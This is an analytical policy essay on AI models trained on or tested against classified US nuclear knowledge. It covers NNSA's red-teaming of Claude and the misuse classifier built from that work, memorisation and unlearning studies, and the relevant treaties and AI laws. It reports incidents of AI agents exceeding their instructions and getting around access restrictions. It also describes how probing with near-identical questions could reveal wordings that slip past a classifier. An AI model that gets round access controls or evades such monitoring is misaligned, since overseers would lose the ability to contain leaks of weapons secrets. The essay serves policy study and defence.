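Agreeing on such a rule might be difficult. Lee's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* describes a 2026 panel for the national laboratories' computing staff, which heard that classification guidance is often incomplete and inconsistent between laboratories. Lee works for a contractor and has some interest in making the problem sound large. But if that is right, two laboratories could mark the same shared model differently.

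### A public model that works out a secret

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson apply the "born classified" reading of the Atomic Energy Act to chatbots. They see a "high chance" of liability for an answer that reveals Restricted Data, even if the model used only public sources.

The main legal precedent dates from 1979, when the journalist Howard Morland used interviews and public information to write an article about the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time, and a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against publication. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper had printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. One preliminary injunction from a trial court is a rather weak basis for predicting how courts would treat an AI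 company.

Classification under the department's rules is also less automatic than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and only in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, but the notice doesn't have to reveal any details. Officials must have reason to expect that releasing the information would cause undue risk, and they can't classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

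Another part of the same rules presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is Restricted Data until the Director of Classification decides. The two provisions are hard to reconcile for a private discovery, which might be presumed secret before anyone in the government has heard of it. There appears to be no public notice classifying anything a chatbot wrote.

A chatbot can't break the law, since the rules apply to "persons", a term that includes companies and foreign governments but not software. The company or the user would be responsible for the output. Criminal penalties require intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own warnings about nuclear misuse could count against it under this test. If courts agreed, companies would have a reason to publish fewer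 warnings, which would be bad for safety.

Zhang and Henderson also distinguish between models by how companies release them. If anyone can download the weights and retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be "born secret". If the company keeps the weights and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be. This distinction is a sensible guide to enforcement, but it doesn't fit the wording of the rules very well. The weights still contain the facts that a filter stops the model from revealing, and someone who stole the weights could run them without the filter.

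The US Constitution might also treat a model's weights and its answers differently. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers text that people write with a model but not the weights. They rely partly on an encryption software case in which, as they read it, an appeals court declined to treat code meant only for machines as speech. If they are right, the government could stop a company from releasing weights more easily than it could stop a user from publishing an answer.

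### What models remember

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage itself and not just text of the same general kind. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, measured how much a model can hold. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights, some of them on random strings, which contain no patterns and can only be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight before they were full. If that also holds for larger models, the capacity of the laboratories' medium-sized prototype is:

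8 billion weights × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 3.6 gigabytes

Sandia's initial training set of 150 million tokens would take up about 0.6 gigabytes as plain text, so the model could in principle hold all of it, but much of the model's capacity was already in use when the laboratories downloaded it. The calculation shows that a lack of space would not guarantee that the model forgot Sandia's text, but it doesn't show how much of the text the model retained.

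Tests with published books are closer to the laboratories' problem. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely various models were to reproduce short passages word for word. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had at least an even chance of reproducing each short passage. That model is closely related to the largest one the laboratories started from. The study also found that even the largest models had not memorised most books.

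A weapons report might exist in a single file, while people quote Harry Potter all over the internet. Models usually remember a text that appears only once much less well. But a laboratory trains on a small collection and may go through it several times, and old reports probably repeat each other's tables and figures. The book results therefore make some memorisation likely, but they don't show what percentage of the weapons archive a model would memorise.

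Guardrails can reduce leaks of memorised text, but not reliably. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial services. They extracted about 96% of one novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% of it from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may have memorised less of the novel, or its safeguards may have worked better, and another attempt might recover more.

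All these tests look for exact wording, which is important in copyright disputes, but they would miss a classified measurement that a model gives in a new sentence. The model could also give a wrong measurement just as convincingly, and a reader without access to the original report might not be able to tell.

### Removing a fact

Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that change a model's weights to remove selected knowledge without retraining it from scratch. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of deleting it. Deeb and Roger restored 88% of the models' original accuracy on questions the models had apparently forgotten, without giving them the answers.

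Newer methods may do better, but it would still be hard to prove that one had worked. A test can show that a fact is still in the weights, whereas a failure to find it might only mean that nobody asked in the right way. Suppose that a laboratory picks 1,000 facts at random from its archive and the model reveals none of them. By a standard statistical rule, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the model would reveal fewer than:

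3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% of the facts in the archive

If the archive contained a million facts, up to 3,000 could still leak, and the estimate would apply only to questions asked in the same way. No generally accepted test can rule out a larger leak.

This matters legally because no date or event declassifies Restricted Data automatically. To release a file, an authorised official has to decide that it "no longer contains or reveals" classified information, and officials currently have no good evidence for making that decision about a model trained on secrets.

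### Whether the weights need as much protection as the archive

A model's weights should arguably be classified like the documents it was trained on, because some of the training text probably remains in the weights, nobody can say which parts, and a leaked nuclear secret can't be recalled. The safe rule would be to give the model the highest classification of any document in its training data. A single Top Secret report among 10,000 Secret ones would then make the model Top Secret.

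The same reasoning applies to a user's need to know the material. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports a concern of Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a model shared across the Pentagon could give people secrets they aren't cleared for. To prevent this, a laboratory would have to limit the model to people with access to all of its training data. If the data came from five programmes, each open to a random half of the staff, the share who could use the model would be:

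(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%

In practice, the same people often have access to several programmes, so the share would be larger. Strict protection could still remove much of the reason for building a shared model.

The main counter-argument is that a laboratory can keep secrets out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on public text, after filtering out material about biological threats. The models lacked that knowledge, did no worse on unrelated tests, and learned it slowly even when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject. But they could still use such information if a user included it with a question.

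That last result is an advantage for a weapons laboratory, because a model with no secrets in its weights could still work on secret documents supplied with a question. Filtering is less useful to a laboratory that wants a model to absorb decades of reports, because it would remove much of that material from the training data.

Filters also miss some secrets. If 1,000 of a laboratory's 20,000 reports contain secrets and a filter catches 99% of those 1,000, ten would still end up in the training data. Even with a perfect filter, the remaining reports could be classified when taken together, as a compilation, and a model trained on them might be classified too.

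Another option is synthetic data, which a computer generates to replace the real documents. If a model rewrites a secret report in new words, the result is still classified, because the rules cover classified information that someone has "paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form". Examples generated from public physics would avoid this problem but wouldn't contain the archive's knowledge.

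A model might also pass on what it has learned through data that looks unrelated. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy picked up the preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. This only worked when both models had the same starting point, and the experiment transferred a preference rather than technical data such as nuclear test measurements. But it shows that reading through synthetic data doesn't reliably show what a model will learn from it.

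### Sharing a model or returning it to its maker

If weights trained on secrets are classified, the three laboratories send each other classified matter in every round of federated training. Cleared staff can manage this, but a civilian laboratory without cleared staff or suitable computers would be harder to include. The civilian laboratory could send weights trained on its own public data, but it couldn't receive the averaged weights, because they would contain what the other laboratories' models had learned.

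An intelligence agency might also hesitate to contribute its files to a joint model. Its files on foreign nuclear programmes may be outside the Restricted Data category, but when they are mixed with Restricted Data, the markings for that category take precedence. Some of the agency's own analysts might then not be allowed to use the model.

The company that made the original model would face the same barrier. OpenAI's cleared staff could perhaps work with a fine-tuned model at Los Alamos, but the company could not load that model's weights in its own data centres to improve its next product. The laboratory could return the original weights unchanged, or send a reviewed report on the model's faults. Even that report could be sensitive if it included a wrong answer and its correction.

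It is also unclear who would own the improved model. Lee describes a panel's example in which one laboratory supplied the data, another organisation the computers and a government agency the money, and existing agreements did not settle who would control the result. The Decoder described the Pentagon's plan to keep ownership of its data, but that plan also leaves open who would own a model trained on the data.

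### What a thief would get

| Way out | If the model has only run near secrets | If the model has trained on secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | A commercial model, perhaps with altered guardrails, but no laboratory secrets | Permanent use of whatever the model learned, mixed with its mistakes |
| A cleared person carries out answers | Material from documents that person could open | The same, and possibly facts from documents that person could not open |
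| Someone breaks into a shared cloud | Conversations and documents from several sites | The same, and perhaps the weights |
| An agent exceeds its instructions | Whatever its account and tools can reach | The same, and whatever the model learned |

Theft of the weights would be the largest single loss from a model trained on secrets. The thief could question the model for years, and the laboratory could neither log the questions nor switch the model off. But the thief would have to work out which answers were true. A state with its own weapons scientists could do that much better than a terrorist group, so the weights would be most useful to governments that already know a good deal about nuclear weapons.

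A thief with access to both the weights and the original documents would be better off taking the documents, which give exact figures and can be much smaller. The prototype with 70 billion weights takes up about 130 gigabytes, more than 200 times as much as the plain text of Sandia's initial training set. The weights add to the danger mainly because more people and computers would have them than would ever have had the complete set of documents.

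An insider with a clearance can take out only small amounts at a time. At 5,000 words a day, carrying out Sandia's initial set of documents would take about 60 years. But an insider can choose what to take, and one important page might be enough. Spies could do this long before chatbots existed. A model that searches documents makes the right page easier to find, though it can leave a record of the search. A model trained on the documents might answer without opening any file, so there would be no file access to record.

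A shared cloud puts material from many sites behind one set of defences. That could make each site safer if these are better than the old ones, but a single break-in could do more damage. NNSA's new cloud is meant to connect the laboratories with the production plants, so a thief might get both the design of a part and the instructions for making it. The conversations stored there would also show what people at several sites were working on.

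AI agents pose a different risk because they could leak secrets without anyone intending a theft. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and got around access restrictions. According to ExecutiveGov, three US agencies have since published ten voluntary practices for such cases, one of which is that developers should confirm an agent is contained before it resumes work.

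Even on an air-gapped network, an agent could move secrets to the wrong place, for example by copying a figure from one secret programme into a report for people cleared only for another. The design Lee describes would limit this by giving the AI no direct access to the archive. Separate software would check each user's permissions and release only what that user may see. But the software needs accurate labels on every file, and according to Lee, decades of the laboratories' classified data have inconsistent labels or none.

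## How classified nuclear knowledge is used to test and filter public AI models

NNSA also uses its classified knowledge to stop commercial models from helping outsiders build a nuclear weapon. In April 2024 its staff began testing Anthropic's Claude in a top secret environment. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with NNSA, that searches Claude's conversations for worrying nuclear questions. The testers ran finished models, and nothing published about the work suggests that anyone trained Claude on nuclear secrets.

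### Why a company can't grade its own model

Suppose a public model answers a question about bomb design with a page of confident-sounding physics. An engineer at the AI company can compare the page with textbooks. But if part of the answer goes beyond the textbooks, the engineer needs someone who has seen real designs to tell whether it is a real secret or nonsense that would waste a bomb-maker's time.

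Anthropic could hire retired weapons designers, but they are bound by secrecy and can't use what they know outside approved facilities. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, who oversaw counterterrorism and counterproliferation at NNSA, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for such tests, and Anthropic made a similar point. NNSA and Anthropic both had an interest in promoting their partnership, but the law supports their claim, since only people with clearances may see Restricted Data.

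Even testers with security clearances can't freely tell a company whether its model's answer is right, because confirming an answer could reveal a secret. The company needs feedback specific enough to act on but too vague to show it how to design a weapon.

### From classified tests to a classifier

NNSA staff began by "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, which meant trying to get it to give dangerous nuclear help. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The setting matters because a tester's questions can be as revealing as the answers, and Anthropic's ordinary service would have received both. The pilot programme ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

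After about a year of red teaming, the two sides began to work on a filter. Anthropic describes the process in its announcement:

1. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
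3. Using example questions from NNSA, the company generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. The company refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.
5. Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real conversations.

The synthetic questions solved a problem for both sides, because NNSA couldn't share classified information with Anthropic and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations.

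It is not entirely clear how the second step worked. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, but the company's announcement mentions only testing. Anthropic might have trained a model on labelled examples, or it might have given an existing language model the list as instructions, which would not change any weights. In either case, the company worked from indicators that NNSA had agreed to share, not from weapon designs.

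### What the test measured

The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying questions and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the questions correctly. Anthropic didn't publish how many questions were of each kind, but the three results make it possible to work this out. All the errors were worrying questions that the classifier missed, so:

share of worrying questions × 5.2% = 3.8%, so the share was about 73%

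FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that the test used more than 300 questions. If it used exactly 300, about 220 would have been worrying and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the worrying ones.

Eighty harmless questions are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the same statistical rule that applies to a search for leaked facts, no false alarms in 80 attempts means, with 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate below:

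3 ÷ 80 ≈ 4%

A rate of 4% would be far too high for a service with millions of users. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions", but the test was not enough to establish this.

Real conversations also differ from synthetic ones. Questions that a company writes to be worrying are usually obviously so, but a careful spy might spread a request over several weeks and accounts, or ask only for ordinary engineering help that is also useful for a bomb. If the test questions came from the same process as the examples used to build the classifier, the classifier could do well by recognising their style. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds and doesn't say whether the final figures come from new questions.

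Anthropic found that the classifier's results in real use differed from those in the synthetic test. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying questions that Anthropic's red teamers sent to Claude. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red teamers didn't know about the classifier, but their questions were probably still more obvious than a spy's would be.

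Anthropic says that the classifier performed well on real conversations. The company can find false alarms by reading the conversations that the classifier flagged, but it can't easily tell how many worrying ones the classifier missed, because nobody looks at unflagged conversations.

### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Worrying conversations about nuclear weapons are presumably very rare, which makes even an accurate classifier hard to use. Anthropic has published neither the number of such conversations nor the false-alarm rate in real use, so every rate in the following example is assumed. One conversation in a million is worrying, and the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The share of alarms that are real is then:

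(0.000001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

The classifier raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. It would have looked nearly perfect in the synthetic test, where almost three-quarters of the questions were worrying.

The result depends heavily on which conversations can set off a false alarm. Most people ask chatbots about recipes, homework or code, and a reasonable nuclear classifier would almost never flag those. Suppose instead that one conversation in a thousand is about nuclear topics and that the 0.1% false-alarm rate applies only to these. A billion conversations would then include a million nuclear ones, which would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or roughly one for each real alarm.

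A second check also helps. The last row of the table assumes this check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 5% of the real ones.

| Assumption, for a billion conversations | Real alarms | False alarms | Worrying conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false alarms in all conversations | 950 | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| 0.1% false alarms in nuclear conversations only | 950 | 1,000 | 50 |
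| 0.1% in all conversations, then a second check | About 900 | 10,000 | About 100 |

People could review 10,000 alarms much more easily than a million. But the second check doubles the number of worrying conversations that are missed, and it may be less effective than assumed in the table if both tools make the same mistakes. A company can tolerate many false alarms if an alarm only leads to a review, but not if it leads to the closure of a customer's account. Anthropic describes the classifier as part of its monitoring for misuse and doesn't say what happens to a user whose conversation it flags.

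### Other developers and the work in late 2026

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. There appears to be no public confirmation that any of them has done so, or that NNSA has tested another company's public models for as long as it tested Claude.

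OpenAI has cleared researchers and a model at Los Alamos, which gave it the opportunity to test its public models with classified knowledge, but running o3 for weapons scientists does not test what ChatGPT would tell a stranger. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, a US government body, test their models for national security risks before release. That October, President Biden told the Department of Energy and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios.

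The Trump administration's newer arrangement focuses on hacking. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets companies give the government up to a month to vet their most advanced models before release. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) says the vetting is voluntary and covers national security risks in general. But the order's classified benchmark is for cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it. The NSA is an intelligence agency and, despite the similar name, is not part of NNSA. A model could therefore go through this process without a weapons expert questioning it.

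It is not publicly clear whether NNSA still tests Claude. When Anthropic announced a partnership on the Genesis Mission, it listed the classifier among "past projects" with the Department of Energy. But the list also included Claude's introduction at Livermore, where staff may still have been using it, so "past" doesn't prove that the nuclear work had ended.

Taken literally, Trump's order of February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology would also have stopped NNSA from testing whether Claude helps with nuclear weapons, even as the public continued to use Claude. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names the Department of Energy as a defendant. If the August ruling in California covers all the defendants, NNSA may be free to resume or continue the tests, but it doesn't appear to have said whether it will.

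The government can also work with Anthropic when it wants to. Four months or less after Trump's order, US intelligence agencies used Mythos, one of the company's most advanced models, to search highly secure government systems for weaknesses, according to the Associated Press. This is evidence of cooperation on hacking, but not on nuclear weapons.

Anthropic can keep running its existing classifier without NNSA's help. But the only Claude models the company has publicly named as part of the classified tests date from 2024, and by June 2026 it had released Fable 5, a limited version of its more advanced Mythos model. Tests of the 2024 models can't show whether the newer ones know more about weapons.

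### How much the testing is worth

Outsiders can't verify the claims about the testing. Anthropic didn't publish the test questions or the results of the red teaming. NNSA supplied the example questions and approved the labels. The Federation of American Scientists criticises a similar arrangement in Trump's executive order, where the NSA's director sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with "no outside validation".

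A disagreement about the Mythos tests shows how little the public can learn from such secret work. Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had found certain weaknesses within hours, which didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. Breaking into a system is much more serious than finding a weakness in it, but the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

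Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published list of worrying questions would help people get around the filter. The federation's proposal for hacking tests would avoid this problem by having research centres that the government already funds, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, assess the government's standards in secret. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. A similar centre could write new nuclear questions and publish only the classifier's scores. This would take some time and money, but it seems well worth it if governments want to rely on the results.

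Another objection is that the company learns too much. NNSA's indicators are presumably vague enough to share, and labeling a single question "worrying" or "harmless" reveals very little. But someone who could submit thousands of nearly identical questions might learn which details matter by seeing which small changes alter the label. A thief with a copy of the classifier could do this without NNSA noticing, and could also look for wordings that get past it. NNSA can limit what the company learns by reviewing only a few hundred questions, as it did here. Anthropic would still have to protect the classifier almost as carefully as Claude itself.

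The most basic doubt is whether a public model can add much to a bomb programme. As far as is publicly known, Claude has never been trained on classified weapons data, and a group without plutonium or enriched uranium can't build a bomb however good its instructions are. If tests of the 2024 models found nothing dangerous, the models may have contained too little relevant information, so the result wouldn't prove that the testers had asked the right questions.

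Other barriers would remain if the classifier failed. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) explains that nuclear safeguards, in the established sense, are meant to deter the spread of weapons through "early detection of the misuse of nuclear material or technology". Inspectors who keep track of uranium could still catch a programme whose questions the classifier missed.

The classifier is still useful, though these are good reasons not to treat it as a main defence against nuclear weapons. A state trying to produce its own material has to solve many engineering problems, and a capable model could help with some of them even without access to secrets. The models are also improving quickly. A test that finds nothing is useful to a government that would otherwise have to guess, and a filter is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

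### Why a weapons-assistance ban would need a testing exception

To find out whether a model will help someone build a bomb, a tester has to ask it to. If the model complies, its answer is the kind of help that a weapons-assistance ban would forbid. A thorough test would also use a version of the model without guardrails, because a refusal doesn't show what the model is capable of, and someone who stole the weights might be able to remove the guardrails. Laboratories and companies need this version for such tests, though the ban would probably prohibit anyone from offering it to the public.

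Lawyers could argue that no exception is necessary, because a tester isn't making a weapon and so the model hasn't helped anyone make one. The example wording in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also covers only deployment, and a test before release isn't deployment in the usual sense. But companies might not want to rely on these arguments, especially in the United States, where Zhang and Henderson think that an answer containing Restricted Data could create liability. A company that learns from NNSA that its model produces such answers would find it harder to claim it didn't know, so without legal protection it might prefer not to ask NNSA.

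Anthropic's experience already gives other companies a commercial reason to be wary of voluntary government testing. Ten days after Trump signed his executive order, his administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a potential security issue. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all its customers. The Associated Press doesn't say that the issue came from government testing, but a voluntary test could lead to a similar order.

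A weapons laboratory could use a testing exception as cover for weapons design. A designer who wants a better warhead and a tester who wants to know whether a model can improve one might type the same question. NNSA employs both, and Anthropic thanked the Department of Energy's laboratories for their part in the classifier. The clearest difference is that a designer uses the answer in the next simulation, while a tester records whether it was dangerous and has no further need for it.

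A narrow exception could therefore require testers to work separately from weapon designers, keep a record of their questions and destroy dangerous answers after grading them. It would not cover a model with guardrails altered for weapons work, which would need a separate exemption. Outsiders would find these conditions hard to enforce because the record of questions would be secret.

An exception would also leave much of the testing to states that already have nuclear weapons, since few people elsewhere know enough to grade the answers. A company in a country without these weapons would have to send its model to a foreign government, which might learn a good deal about the model but tell the company little about the results.

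## What existing treaties and AI laws say about a state's own weapons models

No treaty specifically forbids AI systems from helping with weapons, but older treaties restrict help with nuclear weapons, whether or not it comes from AI. The most important, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), restricts help according to who receives it. Under it, the United States may use a model to design a warhead at Los Alamos, but may not use the same model to help a country without nuclear weapons design one.

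| Text | In force since | Does it bind the United States? | Main prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Yes | Spreading nuclear weapons to more states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Yes | Biological weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Yes | Chemical weapons |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Yes, like every UN member | Supporting non-state actors that seek any of these weapons |
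| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2021 | No, it has not joined | Nuclear weapons and any help with them |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Not in force | No, it signed but did not ratify | Nuclear explosions |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition, and every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

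In Article I of UNODA's copy of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". They also promise that they will not help a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make or acquire such weapons, or encourage it to do so. The promise about assistance is the one that matters for AI, because a model is not a nuclear weapon. It doesn't stop the five from helping one another or improving their own weapons, and it doesn't mention help to terrorist groups.

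Because of the dividing date, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea count as non-nuclear-weapon states under Article I, even though they all have nuclear weapons. The United States would therefore break the treaty if it lent Israel a model to improve a warhead, but not if it lent Britain the same model.

Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive any assistance in manufacturing them. Neither Article I nor Article II expressly forbids these states to help another country build a bomb. Article III limits exports of nuclear material and of equipment specially designed to process it, but a language model is neither. A company in South Korea or Germany could therefore sell weapons advice to a third country without putting its government in clear breach of Article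 I or II, though other rules would probably apply.

### The prohibition treaty and the test ban

Of all existing texts, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons comes closest to a weapons-assistance ban without an exemption. Its parties may never develop, test, make or possess nuclear weapons, or assist anyone in doing so. "Anyone" includes the laboratories of a nuclear-armed state. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) counts 75 parties and another 26 signatories. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that all nine nuclear-armed states have not joined. Neither have the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection. The United States, Britain and France also reject the argument that the treaty could bind them as customary law.

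The treaty could still affect AI companies, because each party has to suppress forbidden activities by people on its territory. Ireland is a party and has made assistance a crime, and several American AI companies have offices in Dublin. If engineers there improved a model that later ran on Venado, their work would probably be too remote from any warhead to count as assistance, since it would have benefited every customer. Adjusting the guardrails so that the model would answer weapon designers would be more likely to count. The treaty contains no test of how direct the help must be, and even its supporters disagree about whether it covers lending money to weapons manufacturers. There appears to be no published legal analysis of how the ban on assistance applies to AI models.

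The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", so it does not forbid simulations, with or without AI. In the preamble, the parties recognise that ending explosions constrains the development of new types of weapon, but the obligation covers only the explosions. India objected to this limit during the negotiations in 1996, partly because states with large test records and fast computers could keep improving their weapons in the laboratory, and AI makes that objection somewhat stronger.

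Simulation would therefore remain lawful even if the treaty took effect, which is unlikely to happen soon. All 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. A state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its object and purpose in the meantime, so a signatory that tested a weapon would have to justify the test. It would be hard to argue that this duty covers a computer model, because the negotiators chose not to ban simulation.

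### Non-state actors

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds all UN members. It forbids states to support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also have laws that prohibit such actors from making these weapons and prohibit others from assisting or financing them.

The resolution doesn't cover the private contractors that run all three weapons laboratories, or OpenAI when it installs a model for their weapons work. It defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", and a company has that authority when it designs warheads for NNSA or installs a model for that purpose. The same company would not have it if it helped a terrorist group. It is less clear what the resolution requires when a public chatbot helps a terrorist without anyone at the company knowing, because the resolution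 leaves the details to national law, and most states punish people for assisting a crime only if they had some knowledge or intent.

### How the chemical and biological conventions separate defence from attack

Unlike the NPT, the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions impose the same ban on every member, but they allow work with dangerous materials for certain purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

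Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each state mostly decides for itself what counts as protective work. The convention has no inspectorate. Members exchange yearly declarations about their defence programmes. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

In the late 1990s the CIA commissioned a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and had it tested, without live germs, to learn how dangerous the original was. US officials disagreed about whether that was legal. The project's purpose was defensive, but the convention's clause on weapons and delivery devices has no exception for protective work. An AI model that designs a more dangerous virus so that scientists can prepare a vaccine would raise a similar question.

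The Chemical Weapons Convention defines protective purposes more tightly, as those "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. Quantities must fit the stated purpose. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals. It may produce up to 10 kilograms of them a year for protective purposes at a facility outside its main small-scale plant. States declare these sites, and an international organisation inspects them.

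Measuring material in kilograms helps distinguish defensive programmes from offensive ones, because a vaccine or gas-mask programme needs far less material than an army. No comparable measure exists for AI models. A single copy of the weights can answer a million questions, and the same copy may help design both a detector and a weapon.

Neither convention's definition of a weapon would normally include a model, but both forbid members from developing the weapons or helping others acquire them. A government that used a model to design a nerve agent for military attack would therefore violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Livermore used Claude to do that, the United States would be in breach, whereas the NPT doesn't forbid Livermore from using it on a nuclear warhead. Protective purposes are easy to state in these conventions because members have given up the offensive ones, which the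 five nuclear-weapon states have not done with nuclear weapons.

### AI laws that exclude defence

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A warhead simulation at the French atomic energy commission would fall outside the Act even if a private company supplied the AI. If the commission also used the system for civilian research, the Act could apply to that use. The exclusion exists partly because the EU has limited powers over national security, which remains the responsibility of each member state.

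The Act's exclusion for defence covers AI "systems", but the Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose "models", such as the ones behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Act's preamble lists easier development of nuclear weapons among them. The Act's exclusion for scientific research, unlike the one for defence, mentions both systems and models. A lawyer could therefore argue that a model built only for defence is still subject to the duties on models. It probably isn't, given the EU's lack of power over national security, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

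The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. The convention does not cover "matters relating to national defence". Parties may also exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided they respect international law, human rights and democratic institutions. Warhead design is surely a matter of national defence, so the conditions on the national security exemption wouldn't apply to it.

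California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with making a nuclear weapon. Its definition of catastrophic risk similarly excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. OpenAI may therefore have to explain how it keeps ChatGPT from helping someone make a nuclear weapon, but not what it allows its models to do on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

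### What governments said in 2026

The NPT's parties review the treaty every five years, and in 2026 they discussed AI almost entirely as a danger to the control of existing weapons. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) reports that an early draft of the conference's final document called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* describes broad support for this idea, though some states wanted a stronger commitment on decisions to use the weapons. The draft the conference president circulated on 21 May mentioned only discussions on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

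*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary. It concludes that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. This may be true of Russia, but Russia is the only objector the paper names, and the United States and China agreed on human control in 2024.

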